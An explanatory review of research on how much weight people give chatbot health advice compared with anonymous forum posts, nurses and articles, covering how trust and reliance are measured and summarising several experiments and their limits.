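# Do people give chatbot health advice more weight than anonymous forum posts?

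## How the weight given to advice is defined and measured

Psychologists and communication researchers measure the weight people give to advice in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on which measure they use. Health advice can come from a clinician, from what strangers have written about the same complaint, or, since late 2022, from a chatbot, a conversational program that runs on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) cites a claim by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, that hundreds of millions of people ask health and wellness questions each week.

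Suppose a woman has had a cough since her last cold and wonders how long such coughs last and whether she should see a doctor. She guesses ten days. A chatbot tells her about twenty, and a nurse on her clinic's phone line gives the same figure. On a health forum, she finds a thread with three replies. One writer got over the cough in fifteen days, another, whose username suggests a nurse, says twenty, and a third coughed for fifty-five. These posts are anonymous because she can't check who the writers are or what they know.

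Message credibility is how far she judges the statement about twenty days to be true. *Measuring message credibility* (2016) offers a short scale, developed for news, on which readers rate how accurate, authentic and believable the content is. Source credibility is how competent and well-meaning she thinks the adviser is, whether that is the chatbot, the nurse or the forum writer. Stated trust is what she reports when a survey asks whom she trusts on health and she picks the nurse. It is a general attitude and may have little to do with this cough. Reliance means acting on advice, whatever she thinks of the adviser, as when she puts off the doctor's appointment because of the chatbot's answer.

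### Rating a source low and following it anyway

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) measured the influence of advice by comparing the judgments of people who had read opposite recommendations. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". When the advice came with an argument, 70% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push approved of pushing, compared with 27% of those who read its advice not to. For the moral advisor, the figures were 75% and 18%. The influence of the two advisers did not differ significantly.

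The people who followed the advice rated ChatGPT lower than the human advisor on moral authority, a measure of source credibility (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). But they rated its advice higher on plausibility, a measure of message credibility (4.31 against 3.79), although the words were identical. Reliance on the two advisors was about the same. Participants gave the credibility ratings after they had made up their minds, and Krügel and colleagues suspect some rationalizing.

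*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with questions that have right answers. In one experiment, participants discussed a series of puzzles with an AI assistant that argued for either the right answer or a wrong one on every puzzle before the last. On the last puzzle, both versions argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. Participants who never learned the correct answers rated the two assistants differently for deceptiveness, but the rates at which they gave up their right answer did not differ significantly (48% with the assistant that had always been wrong and 38% with the one that had always been right).

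*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates how closely trust in health advice is related to reliance on it. In the study, 385 people in the UK read a description of a patient's symptoms and said whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. They then read AI-generated advice, chose again, and reported how much they trusted the advice. Switching could be measured for the 146 people whose first choice had differed from the AI's. Among them, trust had a modest correlation of 0.35 with switching. By the usual method of squaring the correlation, trust accounts for about 12% of the variation in who switched.

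One reason may be that trust and reliance have different causes. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but relied on AI more. They tended to trust sources that seemed knowledgeable, but social comfort had more to do with whether they used a source. The woman with the cough might likewise trust the nurse more but act on the chatbot's answer because she could get it at midnight without bothering anyone. People can also trust AI more without following its advice more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations were the same with either adviser or with none.

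### Weight on advice

When advice comes as a number, researchers can measure its pull without asking for a rating at all. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's, and then makes a final one:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The woman's first estimate was 10 days and the chatbot's figure was 20. If she settles on 14, she has moved 4 of the 10 days between them, so the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 10 and 1 if she adopted 20.

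People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical movement at 30 to 35% of the distance. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. If the woman ignores the forum writer who coughed for fifty-five days, the reason may therefore be that fifty-five is far from her own estimate, rather than that the writer is anonymous. A fair comparison of sources has to give both advisers the same figure.

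A low weight can be appropriate. Logg and colleagues note that a person who hears from one randomly chosen stranger should generally move about halfway toward the stranger's estimate. A better source deserves more weight than that, and a worse one less. Calibrated deference means giving a source as much weight as its reliability on the question warrants.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are very close, a trivial change to the estimate produces a huge ratio. People who move away from the advice get a negative weight, which Logg and colleagues reset to 0. An average of 0.4 can mean that everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it fully while six ignored it.

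The method of averaging also affects the measured weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment outside health, 69 people made forecasts with advice from two AI systems and a human expert. The mean weights were 0.38 and 0.41 for the AI systems and 0.44 for the expert. When the researchers instead fitted a single weight to all the expert rounds, they got 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). In a sample of that size, gaps of a few hundredths between advisers are weak evidence of a real difference.

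### Why health studies mostly use ratings

Few health studies use the formula, mainly because few health questions have a number for an answer. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) describes the standard tasks in advice research as estimating quantities, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities. Health questions usually involve a different kind of judgment, such as whether someone with chest pain should go to the emergency room.

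Researchers show participants a text and ask them to rate it. Landrum and colleagues asked one question about how credible the advice was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and another about whether the patient in the story should take it. They used nine more items to measure how competent and benevolent participants thought the source was. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) asked a single credibility question after each of four texts, partly to avoid tiring participants. Ratings are quick to give, and nobody has to act on a false medical claim to provide one. If a study includes both true and false claims, researchers can also use the ratings to measure discrimination, which is how much more credible readers find the true claims than the false ones.

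A single rating cannot show whether advice changed someone's mind. If the woman had believed all along that the answer was twenty days, she would have rated the chatbot's answer highly even though it did not change her view.

As a compromise, researchers can count changed choices, as Kopka and colleagues did with their three options for care. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this "switch fraction" beside weight on advice as a standard measure of reliance. Judging whether a switch was wise is harder. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), appropriate reliance in health is difficult to define and score because the people asking lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer.

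### Label, text and format

Experiments that compare a chatbot with a human may vary different things, even if they use the same measure. An experimenter could show the nurse's words about the cough to some readers under the nurse's name and to others under ChatGPT's. Any difference in judgement is then a label effect. Landrum and colleagues did this with 1,502 American adults, who found advice more credible when it carried a nurse's name.

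A text effect is the change in judgement when the text of the advice changes but its stated source stays the same. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and other people used to giving advice rated replies about everyday well-being from chatbots and from Reddit, a large discussion site. The raters did not know which replies came from which source, so their ratings could reflect only the text.

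There is also a format effect, which is the difference in how much weight readers give the same claims when they are presented as a chat, a forum thread or an article. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero designed their experiment to make this comparison.

People can therefore trust AI-written text more without trusting the AI label more. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite an example from mental health in which readers who did not know the source found AI-written replies more authentic, professional and practical than human ones. Once they knew the source, their ratings of authenticity fell. When someone switches from a chatbot to a forum outside the laboratory, the name, the wording and the layout all change together, so a survey of which one people prefer cannot separate their effects.

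### The forum as an adviser

The formula assumes one adviser with one piece of advice. A forum thread has several writers who may disagree, and it has votes, usernames and professions that anybody can claim. If the woman's three replies are 15, 20 and 55 days and she again ends at 14, her weight on advice is 4/5, or 0.8, measured against the first reply. It is 0.4 against the 20-day reply from the apparent nurse, and 0.2 against the average of all three, which is 30 days. The same final estimate can therefore make her look credulous or stubborn, depending on what the researcher counts as "the advice".

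Disagreement among answers also gives her information that a single answer would not. If the answers range from 15 to 55 days, she learns that coughs vary, and she may reasonably hold on to her own view more firmly or book the appointment.

How an experiment presents a forum matters. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed participants a forum with a thread structure, voting controls and a username that suggested health expertise, and they acknowledge that participants may have taken the writers for physicians. Such a post is still anonymous in the sense that nobody can verify the writer's expertise, but it differs from a post by a stranger with no apparent qualifications, so results for one kind may not hold for the other.

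### What the theories predict

The theories researchers use in these comparisons make different predictions about which source people will give more weight. Most of these theories are based on cues, which are features, other than the evidence for a claim, that readers use to judge it.

The machine heuristic is the assumption that a computer is more objective or accurate than a person. The concept comes from the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar's work on how a technology's features affect belief. According to Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, people who use this heuristic see computer output as free of emotion and hidden motives. If the woman with the cough uses it, the name "ChatGPT" alone should lead her to give the answer more weight than one from a stranger who might be selling a remedy.

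Algorithm appreciation leads to the same prediction, and one study measured the weight people gave to advice. Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Participants who read that an algorithm had produced the figure gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. That average is fairly close to forum advice because it came from a group of unnamed strangers. But participants saw a single figure with no thread or argument, and the algorithm did not converse. Logg and colleagues also point to older research in which people who imagined themselves as patients were readier to accept an operation on a doctor's recommendation than on a computer's. People could therefore give a chatbot's advice more weight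 than a forum's but less than a nurse's.

Algorithm aversion originally meant avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, though the term is often used for distrust of machines in general. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, then choose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The same happened when the human was another, anonymous participant. Applied to the cough, this implies that the chatbot starts with no penalty but loses more credit after a visible mistake than a forum writer who made the same one. It is unclear how often this happens with health advice, because people can seldom tell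 whether the advice was good when a cough clears up on its own.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route weigh the arguments, which takes both motivation and ability, while people on the peripheral route rely on cues. A worried patient has plenty of motivation but little medical knowledge, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero expect such a person to take the peripheral route. A chatbot's advantage there is fluent, well-organized prose, while a forum can offer votes, shared experience and a username that suggests the writer is a nurse. The model alone does not predict which set of cues is stronger, so experiments have to settle that. It does imply that both sets should matter less to readers who know the subject well enough to judge the claim itself.

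## The same health claims shown as a chatbot answer, a forum thread and an article

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero ran what appears to be the only experiment in which people read the same health claims as a chatbot answer, a forum post or an article. They predicted that people would rate the chatbot answer higher than the article. They included the forum post mainly to help show whether any advantage came from the AI or from the conversational format, which forums share. People rated the forum post highest.

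The texts covered four claims that a fact-checking service had judged between 2023 and 2025. The two true claims were that soaking the feet in warm water helps bring down a fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The false ones were that urine therapy works and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the foot bath is limited, while the claim about vitamin C has broad scientific support.

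Each participant read all four claims in random order, all in one randomly chosen format. The researchers matched the texts as closely as they could in length, structure and information. After reading each text, participants rated its credibility from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible), with 3 as the neutral point. The Polish-language survey drew 574 entries. The researchers kept 405, dropping people who did not finish, did not consent or failed an attention check, as well as 49 who could not say afterwards which format they had seen.

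| Format | Readers | True claims | False claims | Discrimination (true minus false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 141 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot | 146 | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum | 118 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The last column comes from unrounded means.)

For the true claims, format made no detectable difference (p = .51). The whole effect came from the false claims, which readers rated 0.66 points higher on the forum than in the article, and 0.28 points higher on the forum than in the chatbot conversation (p = .032, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.54). Forum readers doubted the false claims less than the other readers did, but their average rating of 2.83 is still just below neutral, which is too low to say that they believed them.

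Across all four claims, the forum averaged 3.02 and the chatbot 2.82. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .077), and its confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.41. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to a forum lead of about 0.4 points. They are hard to reconcile with a chatbot lead of more than 0.02 points, although the machine heuristic predicts that the chatbot would lead.

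Readers were best at telling true claims from false ones in the article, where the gap between the two was almost twice as large as in the chatbot conversation. The evidence that they did worse on the forum than with the chatbot is weaker. The two discrimination scores differ by 0.16, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.39.

Among people who saw the chatbot version, those who used such tools more often did not seem to find the texts any more or less credible (the correlation was 0.01).

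Because the texts were matched across formats, this comparison could not measure any advantage chatbots get from how they write. The chatbot format included the name "ChatGPT".

### How anonymous the forum was

The main doubt about the forum's anonymity is the expert-sounding username, which may have made readers think of a physician.

In *The Effects of Website Traits and Medical Skepticism*, Claggett, Kitchens and colleagues (2022) measured whether people are more willing to follow online health advice when a doctor wrote it. They asked 2,305 American adults to imagine looking up leg cramps for a friend, then showed each of them one of eight web pages that all recommended magnesium supplements. The author was either a physician or a patient, the page looked like either an article or a discussion forum, and the tone was either objective or personal. Willingness to follow the advice, on a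 scale from 0 to 4, was 0.18 points higher when the author was a physician rather than a patient, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The forum's lead over the chatbot on false claims was about three tenths of a standard deviation. If the username had as much effect as a physician's name, it would account for around two thirds of that lead, and a stranger with a neutral username would have only a small lead over the chatbot. This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different advice and different scales, and a username that hints at expertise probably has less effect than a page that names a doctor.

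The forum's voting controls also matter, because they remind readers that other people have judged the post, but they probably matter less than the username. In *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis of experiments, signs of expertise or authority raised credibility more than likes, comments and shares did.

The remaining limits affect how far the result generalizes, rather than whether the posts were anonymous:

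- The article had a photograph and sharing buttons. This complicates comparisons with the article but not the one between chatbot and forum.
- Participants saw screenshots. They could not ask the chatbot a follow-up question or look through a forum writer's other posts, and it is hard to say which source lost more.
- There were only two false claims, so one unusual topic could have produced much of the effect.
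- Women made up 80% of the sample, the average age was 28.6, and most participants were students taking part for course credit.

The forum group was also smaller than the other two, possibly by chance. But if more people failed the format question after seeing the forum thread, excluding them could have made the groups less comparable.

A reader may not know whether a person wrote a forum post. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested whether people could distinguish AI-generated from human-written advice about diabetes and back pain, and found little evidence that they could. Neither living with the condition nor basic training in recognizing AI text helped. Some anonymous posts may be chatbot answers that somebody pasted in, and a reader who trusts such a post more than a chatbot is responding only to where the answer appears.

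### Changing only the name of the source

Other researchers have kept the format the same and varied the supposed source of the advice. In *Who do we follow online?* (2025), Li and Shi showed each of 810 people one short social media post about weight management, either on fasting for sixteen hours a day or on the best time to exercise. They asked participants to imagine that the post came from one of eight sources: a parent, a friend, a colleague, a doctor they had met, a health influencer, a news agency, Wikipedia or an AI chatbot.

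About 51% of people in the Wikipedia and chatbot groups intended to follow the advice, compared with 64% in the other six groups. The 13-point gap varied between 11 and 17 points as Li and Shi added controls such as age and exercise habits. The share who intended to follow the advice was also higher for parents, friends and colleagues than for doctors, influencers and news agencies, by 11 points before controls and about 16 after.

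Li and Shi combined the chatbot with Wikipedia because neither has a single identifiable author. The 13-point gap is therefore for the two together, and the chatbot alone may have done better or worse. Some of the subgroup results also look implausibly large, such as the 78-point gap among people with a chronic medical condition.

None of the eight sources was an anonymous forum writer. The nearest was the health influencer, but participants had to imagine one they had already seen on social media. Li and Shi argue that a chatbot might do worse than a person because people give more credit to a sender they can identify and hold responsible. If so, an anonymous forum writer should have the same disadvantage as the chatbot, without the benefit of being a friend. Li and Shi's own analysis suggests that this is only part of the reason, since perceived credibility explained about 4 points of a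 17-point gap.

In *Exploring trust dynamics in health information systems* (2024), Song, Elson and colleagues gave 243 people at an American college stories about illnesses, with advice from a doctor, friends or family, the medical website WebMD or Wikipedia. Participants trusted doctors most. This may be compatible with Li and Shi's result, because Li and Shi averaged doctors together with influencers and news agencies, and diet tips are less serious than an illness.

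*How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing a chatbot with a stranger. The 543 participants, recruited through a Chinese research platform, read a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The correction was labelled as coming from the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine.

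People found the chatbot more credible than the unspecified source, but they did not believe its claims more. Belief was about 0.1 points lower with the chatbot label, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .71). Belief was higher with the health authority than with either of them.

An unspecified source differs from a forum post in having no username, no personal pregnancy story and no replies. The correction was also true, so the result agrees with what Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found for true claims, but it cannot show whether a false claim would have done better under one label than the other.

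### Comparisons from finance and web search

An experiment on financial advice did include an online community. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote three versions of the same advice for each of eight money problems. The versions sounded like an AI assistant, a financial planner and someone on a forum, but had the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. Some of the 285 participants saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one and others saw none.

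Participants found the forum style about half a standard deviation easier to read than the AI style, and less likely to mislead an inexperienced person. They also thought its source knew less. They trusted the forum style no more than the AI style and were no more willing to rely on its advice, perhaps because these impressions offset each other. The correct labels had little effect.

This weakens the idea that a forum has an advantage simply because it sounds like a person. But the advice was about money rather than health, and all of it was meant to be sound, so the experiment did not test the situation in which Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's forum did best. The participants also read short texts rather than threads with votes and usernames.

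Two studies compare chatbots with search for health information, but neither isolates the effect of the forum format. In *Trusting the Search* (2024), participants trusted ChatGPT more than Google, but they ran searches with each tool, so the information may have differed as well as its presentation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, participants were more comfortable relying on chatbots than on traditional search only for emotional companionship, and chatbots fared worst on medical questions. But "traditional search" ranged from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to Reddit, so participants who preferred it may have been thinking of the FDA.

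### Forums and websites before chatbots

Older experiments compared forums with ordinary web pages, and the forums did fairly well. In one, described by Medical Xpress (2010), Yifeng Hu and S. Shyam Sundar showed 555 college students a screenshot of an article that either discouraged sunscreen, claiming it causes vitamin D deficiency, or recommended raw milk over pasteurized. The author was a doctor or a layperson, and the source was a formal website, a personal homepage, a blog, a bulletin board or just "the Internet".

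According to Science 2.0, students were more likely to act on the advice when it came from a website or a bulletin board, where anyone could post, than from a blog or a homepage, which one person controls. Sundar said the topics were controversial enough to make readers question them, so they resemble Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's false claims more than ordinary health tips.

In the leg-cramp experiment, Claggett and colleagues found no average difference between the article and the forum (p = .60), but people with the most faith in conventional medicine were readier to follow the forum, while those with the least were readier to follow the article. A sample with a different mix of attitudes could therefore favor either format, which is another reason not to generalize from a group of mostly Polish students.

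*Health Information, Credibility, Homophily, and Influence via the Internet* (Wang, Walther and colleagues, 2008) examines why people accept advice from a forum. The researchers put the same tips for cancer patients and their families on a mock government website and in a mock newsgroup post. The 97 participants, whose average age was about 50, were either parents of students or people who had recently posted in cancer newsgroups. They rated how credible the source was and how similar it was to themselves, including in its experiences.

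Among both website and newsgroup readers, people who saw the source as more like themselves also found it more credible, and similarity was closely tied to how highly they rated the advice. People who rated the advice more highly were also more likely to recommend it. A forum writer who has been through chemotherapy would therefore seem to have an advantage over a chatbot. However, the analyses included only 39 website readers and 34 newsgroup readers. Participants also gave all their ratings after reading, so some may have seen the writer as more like themselves because they liked the advice.

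### A design that would settle the question

A better experiment would start with more claims. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest drawing them from a benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. A few dozen claims, half of them true, would make it much less likely that one odd topic decided the result.

The researchers would then vary the format, the label and the wording separately, to tell their effects apart. They would write each claim in two styles, a chatbot's and a forum post's, and show both versions in a chat window and in a thread. The label would name either a chatbot or a human stranger. All the combinations are plausible, because people chat with human strangers and bots post on forums.

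The basic forum post would need no visible votes and a username that reveals nothing about the poster. Other versions could add a claim to be a nurse, a high vote count or several replies that disagree. *Credibility in Online Health Communities* reports a similar experiment with 373 people, which used a mock health community and varied likes and the moderators' medical credentials separately.

Participants should answer each question before and after they see the advice, so researchers can calculate weight on advice for numerical questions and count changed choices for the rest. Credibility ratings would still be useful for comparison with earlier work.

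It would also help to show some participants the sources together, since people looking up a symptom can easily check both a chatbot and a forum. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, participants ranked the AI, expert and community versions side by side after judging others one at a time.

The sample would also have to be larger. If the true gap between forum and chatbot is the 0.20 points that Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero observed, an experiment like theirs would need about 275 readers per format for an 80% chance of detecting it, after correcting for three comparisons. They had between 118 and 146 per format. Detecting the 0.16-point difference in discrimination would take more than 550 per format even without that correction, though fewer would be enough if each person judged more claims.

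## What the source label does and what the text does

Most researchers who have separated the effect of the source label from the effect of the text have compared chatbots with clinicians rather than with anonymous forum users. They usually find that people consider advice somewhat less credible when they believe it came from AI. When people don't know who wrote the advice, they tend to like the AI's version at least as much as the clinician's.

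### The same advice from a nurse and from ChatGPT

Landrum and colleagues told each participant that the advice came from one of three sources: a registered nurse answering through an online patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants read conversations about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether a woman should freeze her eggs.

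Across the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, participants rated the credibility of the advice at an average of 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so the AI nurse's medical training had no clear benefit. Participants were also more willing to say that the patient should take the nurse's advice, though the gap was small (3.36 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT).

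Whether the advice was surprising mattered about as much. Half the participants read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room at once. The other half read advice that was accurate but counterintuitive, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20 points), and it did not differ significantly between the three sources.

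If the effects of source and intuitiveness add together, intuitive advice from ChatGPT is about as credible as counterintuitive advice from a nurse, with both rated roughly 3.4. Intuitiveness had nearly twice as much effect as the source on ratings of whether the patient should take the advice. A forum post that repeats a common belief could therefore seem more credible than correct but surprising advice from a chatbot.

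Landrum and colleagues also predicted that people would see less political bias in advice from AI. They tested this with three versions of the egg-freezing conversation, one neutral, one favoring starting a family and conceiving naturally, and one emphasizing a woman's autonomy. The source made no detectable difference to how politically biased the advice seemed (p = .39). This is only weak evidence against the machine heuristic, because the typical participant saw no political bias in any version and so had none to attribute to the nurse. On a broader measure of benevolence, which included a rating from "biased" to "unbiased", the nurse scored higher than either AI.

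Landrum and colleagues measured distrust of doctors, which they call medical skepticism, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The more skeptical participants were, the more competent they tended to rate the AI nurse, but the correlation was only 0.18, and there was no such link for ChatGPT (−0.04). More skeptical participants also rated the human nurse as slightly less benevolent (−0.13).

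Landrum and colleagues suggest that skeptics may like AI because asking it feels like working out the answer for themselves. That feeling should be at least as strong with ChatGPT as with the AI nurse, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The analysis was exploratory, and a correlation of 0.18 is too small to show that chatbots win over people who no longer trust doctors.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reported a similar result earlier, from two studies with 2,280 people in total. All participants read the same medical information but were told it came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. When they thought AI was involved, even alongside a physician, people found the advice less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

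Mentioning AI can even lower people's opinion of a physician. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either left out AI or mentioned its use for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Physicians described as using AI only for administration still scored lower on trustworthiness than those whose description left it out (3.66 against 3.88), and people were less willing to make an appointment with them (3.32 against 3.61).

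### When the human has no medical training

A nurse has a license, training and an employer, so the gap between a nurse and ChatGPT may come from people's respect for nurses rather than distrust of AI. A stranger on a forum would not get that respect.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment closer to the forum case. Participants debated a health-related conspiracy belief with a chatbot. Some knew they were talking to AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, participants' confidence in the belief fell by 13.8 percentage points when they thought they were talking to a person, and by about 7.9 points when they knew it was AI. It made no difference which of the three people they thought they were talking to.

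The AI label therefore reduced the chatbot's influence considerably, even though the supposed human had no medical expertise. This is stronger evidence than a credibility rating because the researchers measured a change in belief. However, they excluded 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a human. If those people were also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was. The supposed human also had an occupation and answered in real time, unlike the writer of an old forum post.

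The AI label seems to matter less when the alternative is no named source. In the vaccine experiment by Xu and colleagues, people believed a correction about as much when it came from a chatbot as when its source was unspecified. The size of the penalty for a chatbot compared with a forum may therefore depend on whether readers think of the forum writer as a person or just as "the internet".

### When readers miss the label

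A source label can only affect readers who notice it. If participants could not correctly name the source, Landrum and colleagues ended their survey early and deleted their data, so the results apply to readers who knew where the advice came from.

König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults in Germany a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. For about half the participants, a note below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The others saw no source. The study did not exclude participants who missed the note.

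The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy, interesting or comprehensible people found the text, or on whether they intended to act on it. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it (p = .061). But most people had missed the note. Of the 383 whose text had one, 159 (41.5%) remembered that it named a source, and only 135 (35%) could say that the source was an AI.

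If the note affected only the 135 people who noticed it, a difference of 0.17 points across the whole group would mean a difference of about half a point among them, which would be an ordinary label effect. König and colleagues compared people who had noticed the note, people who had missed it and people who had not been given one, and found no significant difference in trustworthiness (p = .12). The people who had noticed it were less willing to share the information than those who had missed it (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice the note, and they may also be more careful about what they share.

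The experiment doesn't contradict Landrum and colleagues, because it compared an AI label with no label rather than with a nurse's name, and most readers overlooked the label. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT can hardly overlook the source, so König and colleagues' result applies better to AI-written text that people come across elsewhere, such as on a website or forum.

People rarely pass the label on, either. König and colleagues asked participants to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote one (3%) mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had read a text without the label, so the share among those who saw it was closer to 6%.

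### Chatbot answers with the source hidden

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, where registered physicians answer questions from the public. They had GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers by these verdicts into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%).

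The study had three experiments with about 100 people in each. In one of them, participants rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

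Participants found the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored slightly higher on average than the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance, as could all the differences in willingness to follow the advice. Worryingly, trust was only 0.20 points lower for the low-accuracy AI answers than for the high-accuracy ones.

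However, "low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong. An answer went into the low-accuracy group even if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes" when asked whether it was accurate. Some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than false, and readers could reasonably have trusted them.

The physicians may also have judged the AI's answers too harshly. Shekar and colleagues had a group of physicians rate the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source, and the group found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate, and these physicians had helped with the original sorting. The label may therefore have influenced the standard against which the researchers judged readers.

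The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison because physicians wrote them quickly for an online platform, and some contain typing errors or scold the person asking. When one patient asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, the doctor began by correcting the patient's description of how pacemakers work. The AI answered that research on the interaction was limited and that the patient should consult a healthcare provider. Readers found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', although the two had similar lengths and scores on a standard readability formula.

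HealthTap answers are useful here because they are more like forum posts than like what a doctor says during an appointment. But registered physicians write them, so the typical anonymous post may be worse. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so the 44% figure doesn't show how accurate current chatbots are. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but its better prose could make the remaining ones harder to spot.

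### Chatbots against the most popular Reddit comments

*When AI Gives Advice* also compared chatbot replies with real forum comments, using 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community of more than two million people who want to improve their self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected the comment with the most net votes and another highly ranked comment, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply. Raters saw all four replies without usernames or votes.

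The raters judged replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to be more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person than even the top comment. The gap grew when they ranked the replies by how much good the advice would do over several months. They recognized the chatbots' replies as AI far more often than they mistook human comments for AI, but they still preferred the chatbots' replies. The older GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on most measures, so a more capable model does not necessarily give advice that people like better.

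The researchers call the raters "experts" but concede that the term may not technically apply. The raters were 161 people on the survey platform Prolific who said they worked as teachers, therapists, nutritionists, personal trainers or career coaches, or in human resources. Many of them would know what helpful advice sounds like, but the researchers did not require a license. A human resources manager, for example, has no special ability to judge whether a medical claim is true.

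Length may explain part of the preference. In a follow-up study with 25 of the posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. The researchers then had a language model improve the Reddit comments in two ways. When the model found and filled the gaps by itself, the comments grew to an average of 317 words, and a new group of 49 raters ranked them best overall. When it followed suggestions from the first group of raters, the comments stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The two versions also differed in other ways, but the results are consistent with raters taking length for thoroughness.

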